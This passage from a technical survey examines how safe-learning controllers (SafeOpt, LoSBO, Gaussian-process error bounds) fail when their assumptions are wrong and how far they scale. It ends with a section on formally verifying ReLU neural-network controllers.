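All four methods use data to enlarge an initial safe region, which they cannot create themselves. Berkenkamp and colleagues need a Lyapunov function and a policy that stabilises the plant near its target. Koller and colleagues need X_safe and its backup controller. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues need a barrier function for a simplified linear plant and a model that is already accurate enough for the ratio to exceed 1. SafeOpt needs at least one safe setting, and *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) lists a set of such settings among the algorithm's required inputs.

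This requirement is often reasonable. A physics formula that is inaccurate at high speed may be accurate near standstill, so an engineer can use classical methods to design a cautious controller for a small region. For the autonomous car in their running example, Koller and colleagues suggest a simple linear controller that keeps it near the centre of its lane. The requirement is harder to meet for systems that have no safe resting state, such as an aircraft that would stall if it slowed down.

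Researchers have weakened the requirement but not removed it. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, the plant had to remain inside X_safe under the backup controller. The 2019 version allows the plant to leave this region, provided it never violates a constraint. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) requires only a linear approximation of the plant that a controller can stabilise, and a GP learns the rest online. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) speeds up the GP in Koller's scheme but still assumes a backup controller and a safe region that the plant never leaves.

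Prajapat and colleagues derived the final safe region for their pendulum from the GP by finding one controller and one Lyapunov function that worked for 100 sampled functions near the upright position. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) aims to compute, from data alone, sets that are safe with a chosen probability under a GP model. Both approaches can certify safety only after someone has safely collected data from the plant.

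The norm bound is just tight enough to show that the cart can safely take its first step. Starting in the middle, the cart can move at most 0.3 metres in that step, which keeps it clear of the walls, and after the resulting measurement the engineer can certify the whole track. If the walls were 0.25 metres from the middle, the engineer could not prove the first step safe. They would need a brake, a better physics formula or a tighter norm bound before the cart took its first measurement.

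## What happens when the assumptions behind the bound are wrong?

The proof for the cart assumes that the model error has an RKHS norm of at most 0.3, that the kernel suits the error, and that the controller uses the β from the theorem. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the formulas for μ and σ still produce numbers that look just as precise. Researchers have studied such mistakes most closely for SafeOpt, which tunes a machine's settings by trial while trying to avoid unsafe ones.

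### SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2

Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants known to them used a heuristic in place of the proven β, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The older formulas for β often gave bounds so wide that the algorithm could not explore. Researchers have reported good results on real machines with these heuristics. But they cannot find a safe constant by trial and error on the machine, because the errors would be the accidents that SafeOpt is supposed to prevent.

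Their first experiment tested the error bound without SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a norm of 10 for a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements at random points, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The GP had the correct kernel and noise variance. With β = 2, the function went outside the bound at some point in the interval for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

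That count had a standard deviation of 3,882, which is larger than its average. Counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average can have a standard deviation of at most about 4,450, so the bound probably failed almost always for some functions and almost never for many others.

In the other experiments, the researchers ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on a single function of the same kind, starting from random safe points. They set the lowest acceptable performance slightly below the function's average, so that part of the range was unsafe, and gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant about 10 percent above the true one.

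- With β = 2, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting.
- With the proven β, the true norm of 10 and δ = 0.01, no run did, although the theorem would have allowed 100.
- With the proven β but a norm bound of only 2.5, 1,338 runs tried an unsafe setting.

The researchers had picked this function because SafeOpt failed on it so often. That is a fair test of a guarantee that should hold for every function the assumptions allow, but it exaggerates how often a typical user would see a failure. They also ran each version 10,000 times on each of 100 functions.

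| | β = 2 | Norm bound 2.5 | Norm bound 10 (true) | Norm bound 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe trial, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

The last row shows how far the algorithm had progressed from the safety limit towards the best possible score. With the norm bound of 2.5, the failure rate for the worst function was 13 times the 1 percent that δ permits. The average failure rate was below 1 percent, so a user who looked only at averages would think that the guarantee had held.

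Fiedler and colleagues conclude that in practice SafeOpt produces cautious behavior but does not enforce hard safety limits. Caution may be enough for a laboratory robot that can fall over without damage.

### Why engineers do not know the norm

The proven formula is useful only to someone who knows an upper bound B on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of this norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a machine into a numerical bound, except in trivial cases. Some descriptions approximate the norm using the function's values at more and more points, but any finite set of points gives only a lower bound. This method also needs exact values, and engineers have only noisy measurements.

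Other descriptions break the function into waves and penalise the fast ones. For the squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1, the penalty on a wave's energy grows with its frequency ω as exp(ω²/2), and this makes the norm extremely sensitive to small details. Suppose that a slight waviness in the cart's track adds to the error a ripple of the form

a cos(ωx) exp(−x²/2),

which has height a in the middle of the track and fades out on both sides. Its norm works out at a√cosh(ω²), or about 0.7a·exp(ω²/2) once ω is above 1.5 or so. For a ripple 1 centimetre high, the norm is 0.012 at ω = 1, 0.64 at ω = 3 and about 1,900 at ω = 5. Even the last of these ripples has crests more than a metre apart and is nowhere steeper than 5 centimetres per metre.

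An engineer may well know that the error has no ripples higher than a centimetre or steeper than 5 centimetres per metre, but neither fact limits the norm. The ripple makes the assumption false, but it doesn't make the cart dangerous, because it shifts each step by a centimetre at most.

Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem either, because β, and therefore the error bound, grows with B. After one trial of a machine setting, with the same kernel and noise as in the two-point example and δ = 0.01, the error bound at that setting is about 0.5 for B = 1, 1.4 for B = 10 and 2.4 for B = 20. If the setting scores 1 above the lowest acceptable performance, an engineer who assumes B = 1 can certify some of its neighbours, but one who assumes B = 10 cannot yet confirm from the data that even this setting is safe. Repeating the trial narrows the bound there, but a large B keeps it wide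 at the neighbouring settings. In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, 30 percent of runs never started exploring when B was the true norm, and 68 percent never did when B was twice the true norm.

It is also unclear what a cautious guess for the norm would be. A guess of 20 is cautious if the true norm is 10, but far too low if it is 1,900. *PACSBO* (2024), which presents an early method for estimating the norm, describes the same dilemma between excessive caution and unsafe exploration. Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions but still take the norm as known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for instance, allows any noise distribution from which a computer can draw samples.

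### When the kernel comes from the data

B bounds a norm that depends on the kernel, so it has no meaning until the engineer has fixed the kernel's length-scale. Engineers usually pick the length-scale that makes the measured data most probable. For the two measurements in the earlier example, 0.2 at x = 0 and 0.4 at x = 1, this method gives a length-scale of about 7. The data are only 2.5 times as probable under that value as under a length-scale of 1, which is weak evidence. Yet choosing 7 instead of 1 reduces the standard deviation at x = 3 from 0.99 to 0.26.

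If the correct length-scale is 1 and the chosen one is too long, a larger norm bound B may not fix the error. A single bump of the kernel with length-scale 1 has an infinite norm under every squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of √2 or more, so no finite B is large enough in those cases.

In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) measured how often error bounds fail when they rely on a kernel fitted to data. On Sarcos, a robot-arm data set with 21 input variables, 98 percent of the test measurements fell outside the error bound of a standard GP trained on 850 points, and 97 percent did when the GP was trained on 10,000.

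These figures are hard to interpret because the bound was narrow. The researchers set β to 2, but the multiplier in their notation is the square root of β, so the bound extended only 1.41 standard deviations on each side. Even with a perfect kernel, about 16 percent of function values would lie outside it. Noise in the test measurements may account for further misses. But under the same test, the researchers' own method missed only 8 percent with 850 points and 1 percent with 10,000.

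The method starts from a prior distribution over length-scales. The engineer uses the data to compute a range that contains the true length-scales with high probability, then uses the model's standard deviation for the shortest length-scales in that range, which give the most cautious model. The multiplier then has to be larger so that the bound also holds for every other kernel in the range. It contains the term 2‖y‖/s, where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements and s is the noise's standard deviation. For the two measurements, this term is 8.9. For a hundred measurements of size 0.4 with the same noise, it would be 80.

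A bound of 80 standard deviations is too wide to be useful to a controller, so the tests used a constant instead. The method also did not work in every case. On a data set of Boston house prices, its share of misses rose from 19 to 35 percent when the training set grew from 50 to 450 points, though the standard GP did worse at both sizes.

The theorem assumes a known distribution of length-scales instead of a known length-scale, and it treats the plant as a random draw from a GP. Capone and colleagues see no comparably simple way to narrow down the kernel when the plant is one fixed function, which they consider an argument for the Bayesian view. An engineer who wants a guarantee for one particular machine could equally take it as a reason not to rely on fitted kernels.

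### LoSBO: a limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should depend only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and connect to what they already know. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), changes one step of SafeOpt. It no longer uses the GP to decide which settings are safe. Instead, the engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant L for the performance J and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After a trial of setting a' with measured score y, the safe set gains every setting a for which

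y − E − L|a − a'| ≥ J_min.

The safety proof takes one line:

J(a) ≥ J(a') − L|a − a'| ≥ y − E − L|a − a'| ≥ J_min.

The first inequality is the definition of a Lipschitz constant. The second holds because the measured score exceeds the true one by at most E, and the third is the condition for joining the safe set. The first trial uses a setting known to be safe, and every later trial uses a member of the safe set, so every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

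In the example of tuning a gain with J_min = 0 and L = 1, suppose gain 3 scores 1.1 and the noise never exceeds 0.05. Every gain within 1.05 of 3, including gain 4, then counts as safe to try. But if performance can really change by 1.5 per unit of gain, gain 4 might score as low as −0.45.

The GP is still used to choose which of the safe settings to try next, so a wrong kernel, norm or β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, and the engineer can adjust β during the run. On the 100 test functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials, failed to start in only 0.018 percent of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for SafeOpt with the proven β and the true norm. The researchers suspect LoSBO did better because β = 2 makes the search optimistic, which is harmless here. However, they computed L from the true functions, which a user could not do, and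 they have not proved that LoSBO finds the best setting.

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to cars in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*. They used it to tune a lateral (steering) controller, according to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), which also says that finding an upper bound for the Lipschitz constant "is not trivial" in practice.

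LoSBO removes the norm and the kernel from the safety argument, but it still needs a value for L, which cannot come from the data. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L from trials does not help, because those trials would already have to be safe. The advantage of L is that it is easy to interpret, as the most that performance can change when a parameter changes by one unit. Engineers can discuss this limit and sometimes derive it.

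Controller tuning is harder, though, because performance can drop sharply where the loop becomes unstable. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plant whose next state is *a* times the current one. With *a* = 0.9999 the state slowly shrinks, and with *a* = 1.0001 it grows without limit. After 100,000 steps, it has either almost vanished or grown 22,000-fold. An L that covers such a sharp change is very large, so it allows only tiny steps everywhere else.

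### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and try to estimate it. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with all the measurements so far, up to simulated noise. Each function is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, with some weights determined by the data and the rest drawn at random from a fixed range. The algorithm then calculates their norms, discards some of the largest and uses the largest remaining one as B. As data accumulate, the random functions resemble the true one more closely and the estimate becomes tighter. A neural network supplies a second estimate that can only raise B, and the theorem does not depend on that estimate.

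The theorem comes from the scenario approach, a body of results about how well decisions based on random samples work for a new sample. If the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 computed norms, B is large enough with a chosen probability. The experiments used 90 percent for the bound B and 99 percent for the noise, which together guarantee that all trials are safe with a probability of about 89 percent. This guarantee itself holds only with 99 percent confidence, because the random functions might be unrepresentative.

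In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low only twice, while the theorem allows about 20 such failures. But the researchers had built the test functions from random kernel bumps too, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of functions. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the assumed norm was 1, and failed to find the best setting in time when it was 25. The new algorithm avoided both problems. It also beat SafeOpt on six simulated control tasks. In one of them, SafeOpt with a low assumed norm repeatedly crashed a lunar lander. These comparisons show the harm a bad guess can do, and a well-informed user might have guessed better.

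The method can estimate a separate norm around each setting already tried. This is a sensible way to handle cliffs, because the roughness of the performance in a region the algorithm will never enter doesn't matter. On a real Furuta pendulum, where a motor rotates a horizontal arm to balance a pendulum attached to its end, the algorithm improved the controller over 30 trials, none of which was unsafe.

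Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem treats the true function as one more random draw. The true function is fixed, and nobody can sample from the process that produced it, so this amounts to having a "sampling oracle" and puts a prior on the function. Instead of choosing B, the engineer must choose how to generate random functions, including the range of the random weights, where a wider range gives larger norms. The researchers reply that assuming a tight B in advance also imposes prior knowledge, and that their version at least uses data to adjust it. This is an improvement, but the guarantee no longer applies to one fixed, arbitrary machine. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues the work on these estimates.

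### Tubes from sampled functions

An engineer who is willing to treat the true function as one more random draw does not need the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) draws many functions that agree with the data and uses the highest and lowest values at each point as the error bound.

A counting argument shows why this works. Take m sampled functions and the true one, all from the same distribution, on a grid of N points. At most 2N of these m + 1 functions can be the highest or the lowest anywhere on the grid. Each function is equally likely to be among them, so the probability that the true function leaves the tube is at most

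2N/(m + 1).

In the researchers' example, N is 1,000 and the scenario approach requires 21,338 functions, for which the formula gives 9.4 percent. Under the full theorem, which is slightly stronger, the probability is at most 10 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence in the sampling.

Only 41 of those functions touched the edge of the tube, so most were unnecessary. A refinement called wait-and-judge counts the functions that touch the edge after the sampling and adjusts the required number. It produced a valid tube from 674 functions, after drawing 1,877 in several rounds, and this tube was narrower over most of the range.

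The researchers used the method to tune two settings of a real Furuta pendulum's controller. A trial counted as safe if the arm stayed within 90 degrees of its reference position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. In 20 trials the algorithm never broke these limits, and the best controller it found allowed far less sway than the initial one. But the theorem's guarantee applies to each trial separately, with a probability of 90 percent. Over 20 trials, the 10 percent risks add up to more than 100 percent, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the run as a whole.

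The method can handle jumps, such as those caused by dry friction, if the engineer includes them in the sampling model. The guarantee then depends on that model. For the pendulum, the researchers chose a kernel, a length-scale of 0.01 and normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they left the effect of a wrong choice to future work. Their quick method of fitting the functions to the data does not in general produce the Bayesian posterior, so even with a correct prior, the theorem needs the separate assumption that the true function follows the distribution this method creates. Prajapat and colleagues also sample functions, but they treat the plant as fixed and therefore need a bound on the norm.

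### Assumptions that people can contest

Gaussian processes still have the advantage that their assumptions are explicit. Fiedler and colleagues could set B to 2.5 and count the resulting safety violations, and Capone and colleagues could work out how an unknown length-scale affects the bound, because B and the length-scale are both specific numbers. A neural network trained by ordinary regression has no assumptions as definite to test.

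When an assumption is explicit, an engineer can also work out how wrong it can be before the proof fails. The proof that the cart stays between its walls requires an error bound of at most 0.25 at the walls. With one measurement at x = 0, this holds for any norm up to 0.35, which is only slightly above the assumed 0.3. With ten measurements each at −0.3, 0 and 0.3, it holds for any norm up to about 1.4. More data therefore make the proof less sensitive to a bad guess of the norm, though they cannot confirm the guess.

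This defence depends on how well people can judge the number in question. Fiedler and colleagues write that practitioners have to assess the assumptions case by case. An engineer can do that far more easily for a noise limit or a slope than for a norm. Sometimes the engineer can replace part of the norm assumption with one that is easier to judge. For example, an engineer who suspects a ripple in the track can treat it as a separate disturbance of at most 1 centimetre and apply the norm bound only to the smooth remainder of the error. The ripple can then add at most 1.8 centimetres to the error bound at the walls, partly through the cart's motion and partly through the single measurement at x = 0. The bound rises from 0.22 to 0.24, and the proof still holds provided that the remainder has a norm of at most 0.3.

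## Which systems are too complex for a Gaussian process?

Even with the right kernel and a correct norm bound, a Gaussian process can be impractical. The cart has one state and needed at most thirty measurements. A real machine may have dozens of states, produce data for years, bump into things and observe its surroundings through a camera. Each of these difficulties has a usual remedy, but some remedies invalidate the error bound.

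### A matrix with a row for every measurement

The formulas for μ and σ contain the inverse of K + λI, a matrix with one row and one column per measurement. A controller that records thirty measurements a second collects 100,000 in under an hour, and the matrix for that many measurements holds 10 billion numbers of eight bytes each, or 80 gigabytes. Computing time grows even faster than memory. Factorising the matrix, the standard way to apply its inverse, takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long.

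If the data and the kernel stay fixed, the computer factorises the kernel matrix only once. Each prediction from n measurements then takes about n multiplications for the mean and n² for the variance. An online learner also has to update the factorisation with every new measurement, which takes about n² more. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* adds that large kernel matrices tend to become ill-conditioned, so rounding errors can spoil the result. This can happen, for example, when two measurements at nearly the same point produce nearly identical rows.

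The simplest remedy is to keep only some of the data. This widens the error bound, but the bound stays valid as long as the engineer chooses the points without looking at the measured values. A controller that keeps replacing old points with new ones is harder to justify because, as Lahr and colleagues point out, the usual probabilistic bounds apply only to data sets that grow.

If the controller always keeps the latest 400 measurements, the engineer can solve this problem by dividing the failure probability δ among all the windows of 400 that the controller will use. A million windows, or about nine hours at thirty measurements a second, would raise β in the earlier two-point example from 5.24 to 7.75. This works only if the plant does not change.

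Bounds for noise with a known limit hold for any subset of the data, but the tightest ones are slow to compute. In the quadrotor example of Lahr and colleagues, the exact bound took minutes for 1,000 data points. A gradient method stopped after 100 steps took 5 seconds and achieved, on average, 85 percent of the possible improvement over the norm bound alone. The closed-form bound of Reed and colleagues took 0.05 seconds, which is still too long for a controller that has to act thirty times a second, and achieved only 29 percent, partly because it could not account for the wind being weaker vertically.

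### Sparse and local approximations

Sparse approximations summarise the data by estimating the function at M chosen places, the inducing points. Training on n measurements then takes about nM² steps instead of n³, which is a million times fewer for 100,000 measurements and 100 inducing points. But the summary loses information, and the usual theorems do not quantify the error this adds. According to *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, researchers have proved error bounds for inducing-point methods at single points, but no uniform ones.

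Local approximations divide the data among many small GPs, called experts, and combine the predictions of those nearest to the current state. The combined prediction can still have an error bound. For example, if one expert predicts 0.30 with an error of at most 0.1 and another predicts 0.40 with an error of at most 0.3, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a combined prediction of 0.325 with an error of at most 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probabilities that the experts' bounds fail add up, so the engineer has to make each one smaller. Lederer (2023), in *Gaussian Processes in Control*, proved that bounds for exact GPs extend to such combinations under weak assumptions.

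*Streaming Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits each GP expert to 50 measurements and creates new experts as data arrive. On the 44,484 measurements of the Sarcos robot-arm data, the method's most accurate version had a mean squared error of 1.7 percent of the data's variance. A sparse GP with 50 inducing points had an error of 6.8 percent and took about twenty times as long per prediction.

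Yang and colleagues state that their error bound does not depend on how the experts' predictions are combined. However, the averaging argument requires weights that add up to 1. Their benchmark tests use a rule called the robust Bayesian committee machine, whose weights generally do not add up to 1. The 2025 review of GPs in predictive control also warns that one family of combination rules may underestimate the uncertainty.

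### Replacing the kernel with waves

*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* replaces the kernel with a finite sum of sine and cosine waves on a fixed grid of frequencies. The GP then becomes Bayesian linear regression with M features. The heaviest computations take about M³ steps, however many measurements there are. The paper proves a uniform bound of the form

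error ≤ (part of f that the waves cannot represent) + βσ(x),

where β also contains a small correction for the missing waves. For the squared exponential kernel, the weights of the waves fall so quickly with frequency that the first term soon becomes negligible. The bound still requires a limit on the RKHS norm.

This method suits plants with many measurements but few inputs. If the engineer keeps the grid frequencies inside a ball around zero with a radius of ten grid steps, one input needs 21 features, three need about 4,200, and six need about 5 million. With six inputs, the approximation would be larger than the 100,000-point matrix it was meant to replace.

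### More inputs need far more data

An exact GP can also need too much data when it has many inputs. In a region ten length-scales wide in every direction, placing one measurement per length-scale takes ten measurements with one input, a million with six, and 10²¹ with the 21 inputs of the Sarcos data. The grid for checking a Lyapunov function grows as steeply, reaching a trillion points with six state variables.

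Yet Yang and colleagues predicted the Sarcos arm well from fewer than 45,000 measurements. This is possible because the arm's recorded movements cover only a tiny part of the 21-dimensional space. A new controller might move the arm outside that part.

The usual remedy is to learn only what the physical model does not explain. *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control using a Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process* (Bartels, Lahr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a miniature race car described by nine state variables and three commands. A GP for the complete dynamics would have twelve inputs and nine outputs. But the car's position follows from its velocity by simple geometry, and the tyres behave the same way everywhere on the track. The GP therefore learns only the model's errors in three velocities, using five inputs: those velocities, the motor torque and the steering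 angle. With ten measurements along each input axis, a grid covering the inputs needs 100,000 points instead of a trillion.

The bound still holds after this reduction if the omitted inputs make no difference. In the experiment, the researchers varied the car's steering offset over time. A GP without time as an input made inconsistent errors, because the same speed and steering angle had different effects at different moments. No function of those five quantities described the car, so no bound for such a function could have been valid.

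Additive kernels model the unknown function as a sum of simpler ones, such as f₁(x₁) + … + f₆(x₆). Ten measurements along each of the six axes, or sixty in total, can then replace the million. The error bound still holds because a sum of kernels is a kernel. But this form excludes any interaction between the variables, such as a drag force that depends on the product of speed and tilt.

An engineer can also build physical knowledge into the kernel. For the quadrotor, Lahr and colleagues use a periodic kernel, because tilting by 360 degrees returns the aircraft to its original orientation. Measurements at 359 degrees then give information about 1 degree. As with additive kernels, the theorem still holds, but only for functions with the assumed structure.

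### Impacts, friction and switching

Gaussian processes with common kernels predict similar errors for nearby states, so they fit abrupt changes badly. A walking robot's speed changes abruptly when its foot hits the ground. In stick-slip motion, the friction force jumps as a joint alternately sticks and slides. A hybrid vehicle's dynamics change suddenly when it switches between motors.

Suppose a step in the cart's track makes the model error jump from −0.1 to 0.1. With a squared exponential kernel of length-scale 1, any function that fits two exact measurements 10 centimetres apart, one on each side of the step, must have a norm of at least 2. The minimum rises to 20 when the measurements are 1 centimetre apart, and to 200 when they are 1 millimetre apart. No finite norm bound is large enough for the jump itself. Exact measurements near the step would quickly disprove the cart's assumed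 norm of 0.3, but noisy ones might not.

Even a function without jumps can fall outside a kernel's RKHS. The squared exponential kernel's RKHS, for example, contains no straight lines or parabolas. In one test, *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* fitted GPs to a plant whose unmodelled part was the square of its speed. With kernels of the squared exponential family, the predictions explained 91 percent of the variation, but the 95 percent intervals contained the truth only about 34 percent of the time. With a Matérn kernel, the errors were larger, but the intervals contained the truth 74.5 percent of the time. A quadratic kernel, which assumes the correct shape, matched the function closely.

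The paper suggests multiplying σ by a constant chosen so that the intervals contain 95 percent of a separate set of validation points. This corrects the average coverage but does not give a uniform bound. If the engineer knows that part of the error is linear, adding a linear kernel works better, and the trigonometric-feature method does this without weakening its theorem.

Rougher Matérn kernels can represent kinks but not jumps. If the engineer knows where the jump is, they can train a separate GP on each side, and the bound holds for each. This fails if the location is unknown, for example when a robot walks on uneven ground. The engineer can then treat the jump as a disturbance of limited size. The proof remains valid, but learning no longer reduces that part of the error.

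The tubes that Tokmak and colleagues compute from sampled functions can contain functions with jumps. In one test, they built random functions of one variable from Haar wavelets, which are step functions, and used them to compute a tube. The tube contained a discontinuous test function after one measurement, and a narrower tube contained it after fifteen. The engineer still has to know what kind of jumps to expect.

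### Camera images and unmeasured states

Images are difficult for a Gaussian process both because they have many inputs (10,000 for a small grey image of 100 × 100 pixels) and because standard kernels compare them by the distance between their pixel values. If every pixel becomes brighter by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. If a new obstacle changes 10 × 10 pixels by 0.5 each, the distance is also 0.5 × √100 = 5. The kernel therefore gives the same similarity to the original image for a slight change in the light as for a new obstacle, whatever its length-scale.

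The usual remedy is to first extract a few meaningful quantities from the image, such as the distance to the obstacle, and give these to the GP. A neural network usually extracts them, and it needs its own error bound. Neural networks can also learn the kernel, but the GP theorems do not cover a kernel that depends on the measured values.

Unmeasured states cause a different difficulty. According to the 2025 review, research on learning-based predictive control commonly assumes that sensors measure the complete state without noise. If a drone has no sensor for the wind, the GP cannot use the wind as an input. The learner can instead use a history of past measurements and commands, but this gives the GP more inputs. It can also estimate the hidden states and the dynamics together, but each estimate depends on the other. Most methods that do this rely on approximations, and the rest take a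 lot of computing time.

The error bound still holds if another method can estimate the state to within a known error. Suppose the cart's position estimate is off by at most 1 centimetre. With a norm of at most 0.3, the model error changes by at most 0.3 metres per metre, so recording a measurement at the wrong position distorts it by at most 3 millimetres. These distortions may all be in the same direction, so the engineer needs one of the bounds that assume only that the noise is limited. The controller must also allow for the uncertainty in position. If no sensor observes a state and no model predicts it, there may be no known limit on the error in estimating it.

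### The scale of recent hardware experiments

Two experiments from 2026 show what GPs and related methods can do on real machines.

| | Race car, Bartels and colleagues | Furuta pendulum, Tokmak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 9 | 4 |
| What the model learns | Errors in three velocities, from five inputs and time | Score and safety margins of a trial, from two controller gains |
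| Data | Every measurement, summarised by 80 inducing points | 20 trials |
| Updates | 30 per second | After each trial of 1,000 time steps |
| Proven guarantee | None for the closed loop | 90 percent per trial, if the function model is right |

The race car's controller plans 40 steps, or 1.3 seconds, ahead and has about 30 milliseconds to compute each plan. Optimising the plan takes less than 7 milliseconds, and the GP accounts for most of the rest. An exact GP could meet the time limit only by discarding all but the latest 400 measurements, about 13 seconds of driving. The sparse GP's computing time stayed roughly constant because it updates its summary with each measurement and can then discard the measurement. Its kernel gives data less weight as they age, so the model can follow a changing plant.

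When the steering offset began to vary, the car weaved along the straights without a GP in its controller and violated its safety margin in some corners. With the sparse GP, lap times hardly changed. The exact GP with 400 measurements did about as well, so older data helped little on this track.

However, the controller approximates its predictions with Gaussians, and Bartels and colleagues leave closed-loop guarantees to future work. They also set a minimum length-scale because smoother models helped the optimiser converge. Longer length-scales reduce σ between measurements, so this choice may make the controller less cautious than it should be given the data.

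The pendulum's guarantee is easier to compute because learning happens between trials, when there is no deadline. The method also learns functions of only two gains, on a grid of 101 × 101 points.

Uniform bounds for the dynamics during operation have so far been easier to test in simulation. The trigonometric-feature method controlled a simulated pendulum with two state variables and a time step of 0.05 seconds. In the plotted runs, it started from 400 measurements. Even in simulation, the researchers estimated the norm bound from noise-free samples of the model's error, which no real sensor could provide.

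## Can neural networks be verified instead?

A trained neural network is a fixed formula with known weights, so a computer can evaluate it at any input and, with more effort, prove statements about its outputs over a whole region of inputs. These proofs hold even between data points, where a learned model of the plant is still hard to trust.

If a network π steers the cart instead of the rule u = −0.5x, "verifying" the network can mean proving any of three things. The first is a property of its outputs, for instance that π(x) is negative whenever x lies between 0.1 and 0.4, so the network never pushes the cart further out in that range. The second is that the network is safe together with the model of the plant. If |x + π(x)| ≤ 0.25 for every |x| ≤ 0.4, a cart that followed its model exactly would never leave that interval. The third and strongest is that the real cart never leaves it, which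 follows from the same bound of 0.25 if the model's error e is at most 0.15.

A bound on the model's error is needed only to prove safety on the real plant. A verifier can treat the error e as an extra input between −0.15 and 0.15, but it cannot show that the cart's actual error stays within those limits. A Gaussian process can show this if its assumptions hold. With the settings of the earlier cart example, if the controller also subtracts the prediction μ(x), the remaining error on the interval is at most 0.19 after one measurement at x = 0 and 0.12 after measurements at −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Because the limit is 0.15, the proof fails with one measurement but succeeds with three.

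### How a verifier bounds a network

Many verifiers are built specifically for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is active when z is positive.

The simplest method pushes intervals through the network. From the range of each input it computes the smallest and largest value of every weighted sum, applies relu to both, and moves on to the next layer. The result always contains the true range of outputs, but it can be far too wide. Consider a network with one input and two identical units, whose output is

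relu(x) − relu(x).

The difference between the two units' outputs is always 0. But for x between −1 and 1, each output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the difference anywhere from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, because it ignores that both units receive the same x. In a deep network, the bounds can become too wide in this way at every layer.

Linear bounds keep track of the shared input. On this range, relu(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above any line ax with a between 0 and 1. Bounding one unit from above and the other from below shows that the output is at most

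(x + 1)/2 − ax.

With a = 0, this can reach 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With a = 1/2, x cancels and the bound is 1/2, so the output lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Good verifiers search for the best slopes automatically.

Branching removes the remaining slack by checking the inputs for which the units are active separately from those for which they are inactive. If x is positive, both units output x, and if x is negative, both output 0, so two branches are enough to prove that the difference is always 0. Branching helps much less with intervals alone. The bound on the difference for x between 0 and 1 is still −1 to 1, and cutting the range of x into pieces of width w only narrows the bound to ±w.

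A network with n undecided units may need up to 2ⁿ branches. Units that are always active or always inactive within the region need no branching, so small regions tend to be easy to verify. Verifiers also search directly for counterexamples, since one is enough to disprove a property.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle.

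A verifier that could always decide quickly whether a network's output stays above 0 could also quickly solve any puzzle with true-or-false variables and clauses like "a or b or not c". Each puzzle can be turned into a network whose inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the unit relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs can also be fractions, so the network includes the expression relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of these expressions and one such unit for each clause, and it can reach 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

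*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verification tools performed on common sets of problems. One set consists of a hundred such puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. NP-completeness concerns how solving time grows in the hardest cases, so it does not rule out quick answers for the networks engineers use.

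### From days to seconds

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 research networks that imitate the logic of the aircraft collision avoidance system of the same name. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores each of five turn advisories. Katz and colleagues checked properties of these networks in 2017. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

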